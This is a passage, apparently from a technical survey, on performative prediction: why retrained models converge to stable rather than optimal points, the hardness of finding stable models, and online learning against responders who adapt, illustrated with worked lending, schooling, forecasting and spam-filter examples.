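For example, suppose a bus company runs θ buses an hour, up to a limit of 10, takes z in fares per bus and pays running costs of θ²/2. With β = γ = 1, the loss is the negative of the company's profit. Frequent service attracts riders, so fares per bus are 0.8θ. Each season the company chooses the frequency that would be most profitable at last season's fares per bus.

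| Buses per hour | Profit expected from last season's fares | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (starting point) | 30 |
| 8 | 32 | 19.2 |
| 6.4 | 20.5 | 12.3 |
| 5.12 | 13.1 | 7.9 |

Each cut looks profitable on the current data but loses money once riders respond. The contraction ratio ρ is 0.8, so refitting converges, in this case to no buses and no profit. This is the only stable frequency, and it has the highest performative risk. The optimum is to run all 10 buses, and raising that limit can make the gap between the stable point and the optimum arbitrarily large.

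On fixed data, the slope of the loss is γθ − βz, which equals (γ − εβ)θ once εθ is substituted for z. This slope is positive when ε is below γ/β, so the company cuts service. The slope of the performative risk has a further term, −εβθ, because each bus removed also lowers the fares on the others. The full slope is therefore (γ − 2εβ)θ, which is negative when ε exceeds γ/(2β). When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which means ρ is between ½ and 1, each refit cuts service even though this raises the performative risk, and the theorem guarantees that refitting converges.

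Miller and colleagues show that γ/(2β) matters beyond this example. Below it, performative risk is a convex, bowl-shaped function of θ, provided that the response meets a condition they call mixture dominance. This means that any fixed model does at least as well, on average, on the data induced by a blend of two models as on a blend of the data each model induces. The loan example meets this condition, and its performative risk has curvature 2 − 2 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

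Even when performative risk is bowl-shaped, with a minimum that a learner can search for, refitting may converge elsewhere. Suppose attendance in the previous section's market forecast is 1 + 5θ or 1 − 5θ with equal probability. Refitting then converges in one step to a stable forecast of 1. This forecast matches average attendance, but its loss is 12.5 because publishing it moves attendance 5 above or below that average. A forecast of 0.04 has a loss of about 0.48, even though it is well below average attendance. Miller and colleagues give a similar example with a normal distribution, in which performative risk is convex however strong the response.

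Whether a stable forecast is optimal depends on the kind of response as well as its strength. If the forecast shifts only average attendance, as in the original market, the stable forecast is also optimal, because the remaining loss comes from the spread of attendance around that average, which no forecast affects.

### Looking for the optimum directly

The bank could have found its optimal weight early on. Its data had a slope of 0.2 when the weight was 0 and a slope of 0.24 when the weight was 0.2. Each unit of weight therefore adds (0.24 − 0.2)/0.2 = 0.2 to the slope, and with μ and ε both known, the formula gives an optimal weight of ⅓. Data from the stable model alone would not be enough, because the bank would see only a slope of 0.25 and could not separate the effect of the sign from that of the interest rates. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that a learner who wants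 to estimate the response should record its predictions, and that randomizing them helps.

Miller and colleagues turn this idea into a two-stage method for responses that shift the data linearly. The learner first deploys a series of random models to estimate how far the data move with the parameters. It then collects data under a model with every parameter set to zero, simulates the response to each candidate model and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. Reaching a risk within Δ of the minimum takes on the order of d/Δ records for d parameters. The alternative is to make small random changes to the deployed model and move it in the directions that lower the performative risk. This needs no model of the response but takes about d²/Δ² records. With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, the two-stage method needs about a thousand records and the alternative about a million, ignoring constants.

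Nudging can get stuck if performative risk is not convex, so the learner has to explore more widely. It can save some effort by scoring untried models on data it already has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that such a score differs from the untried model's performative risk by at most L_zε times the distance between the tried and untried models. For example, after deploying 0.25, the bank finds that a weight of 0 has a loss of 0.25 on the resulting data. The performative risk of 0 must be at least 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.20, so the bank can discard it untried. With many parameters, the search is still very slow. In the worst case covered by the guarantee they report, halving the average excess risk with ten parameters takes 4,096 times as many deployments.

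Miller and colleagues compared the methods on the simulated lender described earlier. At a sensitivity of 100, the two-stage method remained accurate, while gradient-based retraining stopped improving much after about 10,000 records and random nudging never reached a useful accuracy. However, the simulated applicants respond linearly, so the two-stage method had the correct form of response from the start.

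At a sensitivity of 0.0001, both methods that seek the optimum also beat retraining. Slow convergence of the retraining methods is a more likely explanation than a large gap between the stable and optimal models. Applicants in that run change each feature by only 0.0001 per unit of weight, so the two models have almost the same risk unless the weights are enormous. Miller and colleagues, however, take the result as further evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones, even when the response is weak.

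### Goals that the loss leaves out

A school district that flags pupils at risk of dropping out wants those predictions to turn out wrong. If a model gives a pupil an 80% risk and the pupil graduates because the district intervenes, the squared loss is 0.64. A scheme whose flagged pupils drop out as predicted looks better if it is judged by performative risk alone.

The loan example has a similar problem. The stable model already raises the default rate among applicants with the warning sign, and the optimal model raises it further, from 75% to 76.7%. If the two groups are equally large, the overall default rate is 50% whichever model the bank uses, so its choice affects only who defaults.

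Another cost that the loss omits falls on people who deserve a favorable decision and have to work to get it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define social burden as the expected cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\;\Big|\;\text{qualified}\Big]$$

Here f(x′) = 1 means the rule f accepts someone with features x′, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x to x′. The measure uses the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, whether or not a person makes it, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about how people behave.

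Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with a true score of 5 or more will repay. Raising a score by one point costs as much as the loan is worth and has no effect on repayment. If the bank requires a score of 6, everyone with a true score of 5 or more finds it worthwhile to reach it, and nobody else does. The bank makes no errors, so the rule is both stable and optimal. But qualified applicants with true scores between 5 and 6 have to pay to raise them, even though the bank learns nothing more than it would have from their true scores. The social burden is a tenth of the value of a loan per qualified applicant.

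A bar of 5.6 is also stable. It wrongly admits applicants between 4.6 and 5, who make up 4% of all applicants, but the burden is only 0.036. The bank's optimum is therefore harsher on the people it serves best. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) reports that earlier work found the same pattern more generally, with equilibria in which the institution and the applicants merely respond to each other imposing less burden than the institution's optimum.

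Jagadeesan and colleagues add that the burden depends on what the bank believes about applicants. They consider a single score and compare many patterns of behavior. In all of them, applicants spend less than acceptance is worth and never lose out when the bar is lower. The optimal bar is highest if the bank assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. If many applicants actually do nothing, a bank that plans for perfect gaming sets its bar too high for its own purposes and burdens applicants unnecessarily.

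How much a firm can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this, performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by switching to another available model. A bank at the stable weight of 0.25, free to choose any weight up to ½, could change the outcomes of 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of applicants, if interest rates push each group's outcomes in only one direction. Performative power, multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss, limits how far the optimum can improve on a model fitted to current data. In a simple model of competition, a monopolist has the most power and two firms with interchangeable services have none. A firm with no power can lower its loss only by learning, but one with a lot of power can also do so by making people more predictable, whether or not this benefits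 them.

Adding the missing goal to the loss can change the optimal model without changing the stable one. Suppose a regulator adds a penalty of 2 units to the bank's loss for every default by an applicant with the warning sign, and half of all applicants have the sign. The expected penalty is 0.7 + 0.2θ, and including it lowers the optimal weight from ⅓ to ⅙, but refitting still converges to 0.25. In the data used for each refit, the defaults have already happened, so the penalty is the same for every candidate model and does not affect which one fits best. Miller and colleagues point out that, in general, a penalty depending only on the induced data leaves the stable models unchanged, however large it is.

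Even with accurate labels, convergence is not enough to establish premise 3. The response must also be weak enough, or of the right kind, for the stable model's loss to be near the lowest attainable, and performative risk must rank models in the same order as the true goal. If the rankings differ, a model with lower loss can produce a worse outcome, as it does for the applicants with the warning sign and for those who have to reach a bar of 6. A designer whose goal concerns what happens to the responders has to predict how they would react to each candidate model, or try the candidates out.

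## Strong responses: cycles, several fixed points and computational hardness

The convergence theorem for repeated refitting applies only when the contraction ratio ρ is below 1. When people respond more strongly, a stable model may not exist, or refitting may end at a bad one even though a better one exists. Even when a stable model exists, finding it may take impossibly long.

### A response with a jump

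Suppose a school district predicts the same dropout risk θ for a group of similar pupils and gives them extra help if θ is at least ½. They all graduate with help and all drop out without it, so the outcome y is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Under squared loss, the best fit is the observed outcome, so refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no prediction is stable. The performatively optimal prediction is ½, with a loss of ¼, even though nobody then drops out.

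Perdomo and colleagues use this example, without the schools, to show why they need a limit on sensitivity. Raising θ from 0.4999 to 0.5 changes every outcome, so no finite ε bounds the response. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to evidence of a similar jump in Wisconsin public schools, where the chance of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted score below which pupils get help. The district's data as a whole need not jump, though, because a small change in the model moves only a few pupils across the cutoff if their scores are spread out. The problem is worst when many pupils share a score.

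Now suppose the dropout rate falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as θ rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The sensitivity is 50, and so is ρ. A prediction of ½ is now stable, because half the pupils then drop out. But refitting from any other starting point soon alternates between 0 and 1 again.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if ε is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded convex set. With one parameter, this is because refitting from the lowest permitted value can't give a lower one, and refitting from the highest can't give a higher one. So if the refit varies continuously with θ, it must equal θ at some permitted value.

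This argument also gives a way to find the stable model. The district deploys the midpoint of the range, keeps the upper half if the refit is higher and the lower half if it is lower, and repeats. Ten deployments narrow the range about a thousandfold, however large ρ is. With many parameters, the proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a stable model exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it.

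### Several stable forecasts

The earlier market forecast shows how a problem can have more than one stable model. Let average attendance be 1 + 1.2θ, and let the website publish only forecasts between −10 and 10. Refitting from 0 would make the forecast grow without bound if there were no limits, but with them it reaches 10 on the seventh refit and stays there. Attendance at a forecast of 10 averages 13, but 10 is the closest figure the site may publish.

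There are three stable forecasts:

| Stable forecast | Average attendance | Error | Refitting reaches it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −11 | 1 | any forecast below −5 |
| −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 only |
| 10 | 13 | 3 | any forecast above −5 |

The starting point determines the outcome. A site that starts at 0 ends with the largest error in the permitted range, even though a perfectly accurate forecast exists.

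If the limits instead apply to attendance itself, so that it can't go above 10 or below −10, the sequence of refits is the same, but all three stable forecasts now come true. Judging by accuracy alone, the site then has no reason to prefer a full market to an empty one.

### Why a stable model can be hard to find

A problem is efficiently solvable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In one example, a large triangle is divided into a grid of small ones, and each grid point has one of three colours. If the large triangle's corners have different colours, and the points on each side have only the colours of that side's two corners, some small triangle must have corners of all three colours. When a short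 program supplies the colours and each side has 2¹⁰⁰ points, nobody knows a method that always finds such a triangle in a practical time. Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game can gain by changing strategy alone, is among the hardest problems in the class. A problem is PPAD-hard if solving it efficiently would make every problem in PPAD efficiently solvable. Most researchers doubt that every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, but nobody has proved this.

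Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ may be slightly above 1. They require only an approximate answer. A model θ* is stable to within a tolerance δ if, for every permitted θ,

$$(\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)\;\ge\;-\delta$$

That is, moving to another permitted model would reduce the loss by at most δ, judging by the slope of the loss on the current data. The problem is hard even if ρ is at most 1 + δ/0.0147, or about 1 + 68δ. For a tolerance δ of 0.001, this bound is 1.068.

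Finding a stable model can be hard even in a simple setting, where the loss is ½‖θ − z‖², the outcome is z = Mθ + b for a fixed matrix M and vector b, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. Without those limits, a stable model would be a solution of the linear equations θ = Mθ + b. With them, each parameter of a stable model may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, as the market forecast is at −10, 10 and −5. If we know which of the three applies to each parameter, we can find the model with linear algebra. But 20 parameters have 3²⁰ possible patterns, or about 3.5 billion. There are better methods than checking every pattern, but nobody knows one that is efficient in every case.

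A more general construction turns any fixed-point problem into a refitting problem. Suppose we want a point that a continuous function T leaves unchanged. Keep the same loss, and let the population respond with

$$z=g(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta+\lambda\,T(\theta)$$

The best fit to these data is g(θ), so θ is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. If T stretches distances by at most a factor L, then ρ is at most 1 + λL. With L = 5 and λ = 0.01, ρ is at most 1.05. A small λ requires more precision, because each refit moves the model only λ times as far as T would. With λ = 0.01, finding a point that T moves by at most 0.1 requires finding a model that refitting moves by at most 0.001.

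The formula for g also describes a learner that takes only a small step towards each new fit. Small steps can therefore bring the expansion per round arbitrarily close to 1 without making the fixed points any easier to find.

A second result does not depend on any belief about PPAD. In 1989 Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that, for functions of d ≥ 3 parameters, any method that learns about T only by evaluating it needs at least on the order of

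$$\Big(\big(\tfrac{1}{\delta}-10\big)L'\Big)^{d-2}$$

evaluations in the worst case, where L′ limits how fast T(θ) − θ can change. With L′ = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, each extra parameter multiplies this number by ten. Since a refit reveals as much as evaluating T, Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that the number of refits can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This holds even for a learner that chooses freely which model to deploy next.

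The two results describe different obstacles. If the learner knows that the response has the form Mθ + b and observes z exactly, it can recover M and b from d + 1 well-chosen deployments, and the remaining difficulty is computation. If the response can be any continuous function, the learner may need exponentially many deployments just to gather enough information about it.

### Algorithms for ρ near 1

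At ρ = 1, refitting can fail to converge even though a stable model is still easy to find. A refit never takes the model further from a stable one, so the stable model is at least as close to the refit as to the deployed model. The learner can therefore rule out every model that is closer to the deployed one. In the market with a slope of −1, publishing a forecast of 0 gives a refit of 1, so the stable forecast is at least ½. Publishing 1 gives a refit of 0, so the stable forecast is at most ½. Ordinary refitting alternates between 0 and 1 forever, but the learner can conclude from the same two refits that the stable forecast is ½.

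With more parameters, the ellipsoid algorithm uses cuts of this kind to shrink the region that can contain a stable model. Its running time depends on the number of parameters and the precision, but unlike that of ordinary refitting, it does not grow without bound as ρ approaches 1. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the method to ρ slightly above 1, and an algorithm published by Jelena Diakonikolas in 2025 handles larger ρ but takes longer. In the table, c and c′ do not depend on δ.

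| Known upper limit on ρ | Finding a model stable to within δ |
|---|---|
| below 1 | refitting converges, but slowly near 1 |
| 1 | refitting may cycle; the ellipsoid algorithm is efficient |
| 1 + cδ⁴ | the ellipsoid algorithm is still efficient |
| 1 + c′δ | Diakonikolas's algorithm takes time polynomial in 1/δ |
| 1 + 68δ | PPAD-hard |

The last two limits differ only in the factor that multiplies δ, so there is little room for a better general algorithm.

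These algorithms use exact refits. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the first method that finds a single stable model from finite samples when ρ is exactly 1. The number of deployments it needs grows roughly in proportion to d log(1/δ), which matters to a firm that has plenty of data but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

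### Adding a penalty

The obvious remedy for a large ρ is regularization, the penalty on large parameters used earlier to supply missing curvature. Adding (a/2)‖θ‖² to the loss raises γ by a without changing how fast the gradient varies with the data, so refitting always converges if a is large enough.

In the market with a slope of 1.2 and a loss of (y − θ)²/2, the penalized refit is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{1+1.2\,\theta_t}{1+a}$$

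Refitting converges when the penalty weight a is above 0.2. With a = 0.5, the forecast settles at 3.33, while attendance averages 5. With a = 1, the forecast settles at 1.25, while attendance averages 2.5. The error stays above 1 no matter how heavy the penalty is.

The accurate forecast of −5 is no longer stable under any of these penalties. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization may remove the equilibria worth finding, as it does here. A penalty centred on −5 instead of 0 would preserve the accurate forecast, but the site would have to know that forecast before choosing the penalty.

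The penalty may also have to be very large. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that the gradient in their lending simulation changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the data. At a sensitivity ε of 80, γ would have to exceed 160 to bring the ratio below 1, about 3,000 times the value they used. This would hold the weights so close to zero that almost all applicants would get the same score. Their guarantee that a suitable penalty raises performative risk only slightly doesn't apply here, because it requires ε to be below 1.

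When ρ is exactly 1, a temporary pull toward the starting model is enough for convergence. Halpern iteration averages each refit with the starting model, whose weight falls from ½ to ⅓ to ¼ and so on. In the market with a slope of −1, this gives forecasts of 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which approach the stable value of ½. The pull fades, so it doesn't bias the result. But at a slope of 1.2, the forecasts still diverge once the pull has weakened.

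Regularization can be worthwhile for reasons other than convergence. In *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025) study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. They find that the best penalty grows with the overall strength of the response, so a learner can set it in advance. When there are more features than samples, the right penalty also improves performance by making the estimates less noisy. But they choose the penalty for predictive accuracy, and it may be too small to make refitting converge.

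### Hard cases and actual systems

PPAD-hardness means that no efficient algorithm finds a stable model for every response, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. A particular lender's problem may still be easy. Its ρ may be large only because of changes in the data that don't affect the fit, or its applicants may react to just a few of the model's parameters. If only three weights affect behaviour, the search is essentially three-dimensional, however many weights the model has.

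In the hard cases with ρ barely above 1, every model nearly fits the data it produces. With λ = 0.01 in the construction above, the outcome is 99% a copy of the deployed model and 1% the function T, so a lender satisfied with a rough fit could stop at any model. For coarser tolerances the proof needs a stronger response, with ρ as high as 2 when δ is 0.0147. The result is therefore more worrying for systems that people respond to strongly than for those just past the threshold.

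The structure of the response may also affect how hard it is to find a stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for a version of strategic classification in which the institution's choice of rule also sets applicants' costs of changing their features, as it might through audits and penalties. They leave open whether the problem is hard in ordinary strategic classification, where those costs are fixed, and suspect that it may be easier. The optimum is hard to find even with fixed costs, as Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues showed in 2016. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it can be hard to find even a rule that can't be improved by changing a single decision.

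The hardness results rule out a general version of premise 2 in the reply to Goodhart's law. Refitting is a procedure for finding a stable model, so it can't settle quickly in every case if no efficient procedure can find a stable model in every case. A learner that chooses at random among several models avoids the hardness, as Farina and Perdomo show in their work on online algorithms. Someone who relies on a single model needs evidence about how the population responds in their particular case. Testing a model that has already settled is much easier than finding one, since the learner only has to deploy it, collect enough data and check whether the next refit changes it.

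## Online learning against a responder that adapts

The school district in the previous section alternates between predicting 0 and 1 because each refit uses only the latest year's data. It could learn more by also using data from earlier years. Online learning, the branch of learning theory that studies repeated decisions, has algorithms that use the whole history. Their guarantees hold even when an adversary picks the data.

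### Regret and follow-the-leader

In round t, the learner deploys a model θₜ, a record zₜ arrives, and the learner incurs the loss ℓ(zₜ; θₜ). External regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, with the records held as they were:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta)$$

An algorithm has no regret if R_T grows more slowly than T on every sequence of records, so that regret per round goes to zero. The guarantee must hold even if somebody chooses each record after seeing θₜ, so it is useful when people respond to the model.

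The simplest such algorithm is follow-the-leader, which refits on all past data and deploys the model with the lowest total loss. With squared loss and a single prediction to make, it predicts the average of all past outcomes.

In the district's case, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Starting from a prediction of 1, the two ways of refitting give:

| Round | Refit on the last round | Loss | Refit on all rounds | Loss |
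|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Follow-the-leader predicts exactly ½ in every later odd round and slightly less than ½ in every even round, with a shortfall that shrinks towards zero. Its average loss is 0.275 over the first 100 rounds and approaches 0.25. Half of those 100 outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best single prediction in hindsight is ½, with a total loss of 25. The external regret is therefore about 2.5 for follow-the-leader and 75 for refitting on the last round alone.

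The performatively optimal prediction, ½, has almost the same squared loss as follow-the-leader, but with it every pupil graduates. Under follow-the-leader, the prediction is just below ½ every other year, and all of that year's pupils drop out.

### Why the mixture is stable

No single prediction is stable in this example, but a random choice among several can be. A stable mixture is a random choice among models that no single model beats on the data the mixture induces. Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret algorithm produces one. Run the algorithm for T rounds, and let μ pick one of the T deployed models, each with equal probability. Then, on average over the records drawn,

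$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')\;+\;\frac{R_T}{T}$$

where R_T is now the algorithm's guaranteed limit on regret. The theorem assumes nothing about the distribution map D except that losses are bounded. In the district's case, the mixture of the first 100 predictions is stable to within 0.025. An even mixture of 0 and 1, which is what refitting on the last round produces, is far from stable. Its loss is 1, and a prediction of ½ would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

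To prove the theorem, take any rival model θ′. Let aₜ be the amount by which the rival is expected to beat θₜ on data from D(θₜ), and let bₜ be the amount by which it actually does so on the record zₜ:

$$a_t=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta_t)-\ell(z;\theta')\big],\qquad b_t=\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\ell(z_t;\theta')$$

The mixture uses each θₜ equally often, so the rival's expected advantage over the mixture is the average of the aₜ. The sum of the bₜ is at most R_T by the definition of regret. We still need to show that replacing aₜ with bₜ makes no difference on average.

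The algorithm chooses θₜ before zₜ is drawn afresh from D(θₜ), so the expected value of bₜ, given everything that happened earlier, is aₜ. The differences aₜ − bₜ therefore have expected value zero given the past, which makes them a martingale difference sequence. Their sum also has expected value zero, however the algorithm uses earlier data to choose each θₜ. So the average of the aₜ is, in expectation, at most R_T/T.

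The contraction proof required a bound on the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′). This argument never compares two induced distributions, so it holds however strongly or abruptly the population responds. The effects of chance don't cancel exactly in a single run, but Farina and Perdomo show that, with high probability, what remains shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

How quickly the mixture becomes stable depends on the loss. Suppose the loss has a gradient of at most G, and no two permitted models are more than W apart. If the loss is convex, gradient descent with step size W/(G√t) gives a mixture that is stable to within

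$$\frac{3GW}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

If the loss has strong convexity γ, both follow-the-leader and gradient descent with step size 1/(γt) achieve

$$\frac{G^2\,(1+\log T)}{2\gamma T}$$

For the district, G = 2, W = 1 and γ = 2. After 10,000 rounds the two bounds are 0.03 and 0.001.

Follow-the-leader can fail when the loss has no curvature. In the earlier counterexample with the loss yθ and the outcome y = 0.01θ, follow-the-leader alternates between −1 and 1 forever, as ordinary refitting does, while gradient descent with shrinking steps converges to 0. Squared loss also lacks strong convexity on individual records once a model has several features. For squared and logistic loss, Farina and Perdomo use the online Newton step, which takes into account the curvature of past losses. It makes the mixture stable to within order d log T/T, where d is the number of parameters.

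The result extends to several learners whose models jointly affect the data. Earlier work required the square root of the sum of their squared contraction ratios to be below 1. Ten navigation services with a ratio of 0.4 each would fail this test together (1.26), although each would pass it alone. If all ten run no-regret algorithms, a random draw from their joint history is stable for all of them, however strongly drivers respond.

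A learner must keep randomizing to have this stability. It can't deploy the average of its models instead. In the district's case that average is about ½, and no single prediction there is stable. The theorem also requires people to respond to the model the learner draws. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, distinguish this from the case where applicants know only the odds of each model and respond to the whole lottery. If a bank kept its draw secret, it would see data that no single model in the mixture induces, and the theorem would not apply.

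### Averaging over history and E-stability

Using all past data can also make the deployed models themselves converge. In the market forecast, where average attendance is 1 + sθ, follow-the-leader publishes the average of all past attendance figures:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{t}\,\big(1+s\theta_t-\theta_t\big)$$

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable forecast by 1 − (1 − s)/t. If s is below 1, this factor is eventually between 0 and 1, and the distance shrinks to zero. If s is above 1, the factor is always above 1.

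| Slope s | Successive forecasts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0, 1, 0.4, 0.44, 0.448, 0.451 | settles at 0.4545 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.25, 1.375, 1.453 | settles at 2, slowly |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 1.6, 2.04, 2.39 | runs away, slowly |

Ordinary refitting converges only if |s| is below 1, but with averaging it converges whenever s is below 1. When the slope is negative, the site overshoots in alternating directions, and these errors cancel in the average. Even at s = −5, the forecast settles after swinging widely at first. But at s = 1.2 with a forecast above −5, attendance always exceeds the forecast, so the average keeps rising.

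Economists call this condition expectational stability, or E-stability, a concept developed largely by George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja. They study economies in which people forecast prices from past data and the forecasts affect prices. An equilibrium is E-stable if forecasts near it return to it when people gradually adjust their forecasts towards the outcomes those forecasts produce. With one forecast, this means the outcome rises by less than one unit for each unit the forecast rises.

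As with the two-round average, using old data slows convergence when ordinary refitting would converge. At s = 0.5, seven ordinary refits reduce an initial error of 2 to less than 0.02, while follow-the-leader takes about 3,200 rounds. Averaging also slows divergence. At s = 1.2, the distance from −5 grows like t^0.2, so the number of rounds must increase about 32-fold for the distance to double.

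Slower divergence doesn't lead to a better forecast. If the site can publish only figures between −10 and 10, follow-the-leader reaches 10 in about the 160th week instead of on the seventh refit, and stays there. Its mixture then puts almost all its weight on 10. This is consistent with the theorem because 10 is stable under those limits, but the accurate forecast is −5.

### When the comparison lets people react

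External regret compares the learner's choices with alternatives on the data that the learner's choices produced, even though the alternatives would have produced different data. Once the bus company from earlier has cut its service to nothing, fares per bus are zero, and no other frequency would have been more profitable on those data. Its external regret per season is then zero, but running all 10 buses would have earned it a profit of 30 every season.

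Stackelberg regret counts that lost profit. It is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model when the responder would have reacted to that model instead. If zₜ(θ) is the record that person t would produce when facing θ, it equals

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(z_t(\theta_t);\theta_t\big)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(z_t(\theta);\theta\big)$$

Stackelberg regret is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied games in which one player commits to a move before the other responds. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that performatively optimal models correspond to equilibria of such games, and stable models to Nash equilibria. A learner whose Stackelberg regret per round approaches zero does about as well as the optimal model, whereas low external regret implies only stability.

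*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) shows that a learner cannot always keep both kinds of regret low. In the paper's example, a spam filter chooses between two classifiers, here called A and B, and senders can alter their messages slightly. The table gives the share of messages that each classifier gets wrong.

| | On messages written for A | On messages written for B |
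|---|---|---|
| Errors of A | 20% | 90% |
| Errors of B | 5% | 25% |

A is the better choice because using it leads to 20% errors, while using B leads to 25%. But whichever classifier is in use, B makes fewer errors on the messages collected. A does very badly on messages written for B because three-quarters of all mail is legitimate but falls slightly short of A's standard. Those senders would make a small edit to get past A, but they have no reason to when B is in use. B does better on messages written for A because spammers who write for A don't get past B, though they would if they wrote for B.

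If a is the share of rounds in which the filter uses A, its external regret per round is 0.15a and its Stackelberg regret per round is 0.05(1 − a), so no choice of a makes both zero. An algorithm with no external regret ends up using B in almost every round. The resulting mixture is stable, but over 1,000 messages the filter makes about 50 more errors than if it had always used A.

Responders may also remember what the learner did in earlier rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, examine a version of regret that lets the loss depend on the current action but holds the responder's reactions to past actions fixed. They object that this compares the learner with someone who played a different sequence of actions while the responder kept reacting to the original one. If some action makes the responder impose the maximum loss on every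 action in the next round, a learner can even game this measure by repeating that action, which keeps regret low because every alternative looks equally bad.

Policy regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played a different sequence of actions from the start. When responders have no memory, policy regret is the same as Stackelberg regret. When responders have unlimited memory, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose an adversary imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner's first action was x, and no loss otherwise. Over T rounds, a learner that chooses x first with probability p loses about pT on average, while one that always played something else would lose nothing. The usual regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

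Arora and colleagues also show how to handle an adversary that remembers only a fixed number of past rounds. The learner repeats each action for a batch of rounds longer than the adversary's memory and treats the batch's average loss as a single observation. This converts an algorithm with regret of order √T into one with policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the learner would use batches of about 100 and have a policy regret of around 10,000, compared with a regret of 1,000 for the original algorithm.

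### Keeping Stackelberg regret low

Even without memory, Stackelberg regret is harder to control than external regret. The learner can score every model on the record it observes, but it doesn't see the records that other models would have led to. To estimate those models' losses, it has to either try them out or know something about how people respond.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) assumes that spammers weigh a higher score against the cost of changing a message, and that the learner knows neither their original messages nor their individual costs. Dong and colleagues find conditions under which the learner's loss is still convex after people respond. For example, suppose there is one feature x with weight θ, and moving the feature by w costs a spammer w²/2. The spammer then moves it by θ and gets a score of θx + θ². Both this score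 and the usual loss on a spam message are convex in θ.

The learner can then deploy slightly perturbed classifiers and use the resulting losses to estimate which direction lowers its loss. Legitimate senders don't change their messages in this model, so the learner can compute the direction directly from their mail. Over n messages, Stackelberg regret is of order √n if no sender is strategic and √d·n^(3/4) if a fixed share are. With ten features and a million messages, the regret per message is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, ignoring constants.

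Convexity usually fails when people care only about being accepted. They move just far enough to cross the boundary, or not at all if it is too far away, so a small change in the classifier can change their behavior abruptly. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows how this affects the perceptron, an algorithm that adds a wrongly rejected point to its weights and subtracts a wrongly accepted one.

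Suppose a qualified applicant is at (0, −1), an unqualified one is at (−0.5, −1), and each can move by up to 0.5. The perceptron accepts anyone whose weighted score is at least 0. If the weights are (1, 0), the unqualified applicant moves to (0, −1) and is accepted. The perceptron corrects this mistake by subtracting that point from its weights, which gives (1, 1). The qualified applicant is now 0.71 from the boundary, too far to reach it, and is wrongly rejected. Adding their point to the weights restores (1, 0). If the two applicants keep arriving in turn, every further decision is wrong.

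The weights (1, 0.5) would classify both applicants correctly, because the qualified one is 0.45 from the boundary and the unqualified one is 0.89 from it. The learner can't determine this from its records, because every record in the cycle is at (0, −1), with half labelled qualified and half unqualified, so every classifier gets half of them wrong.

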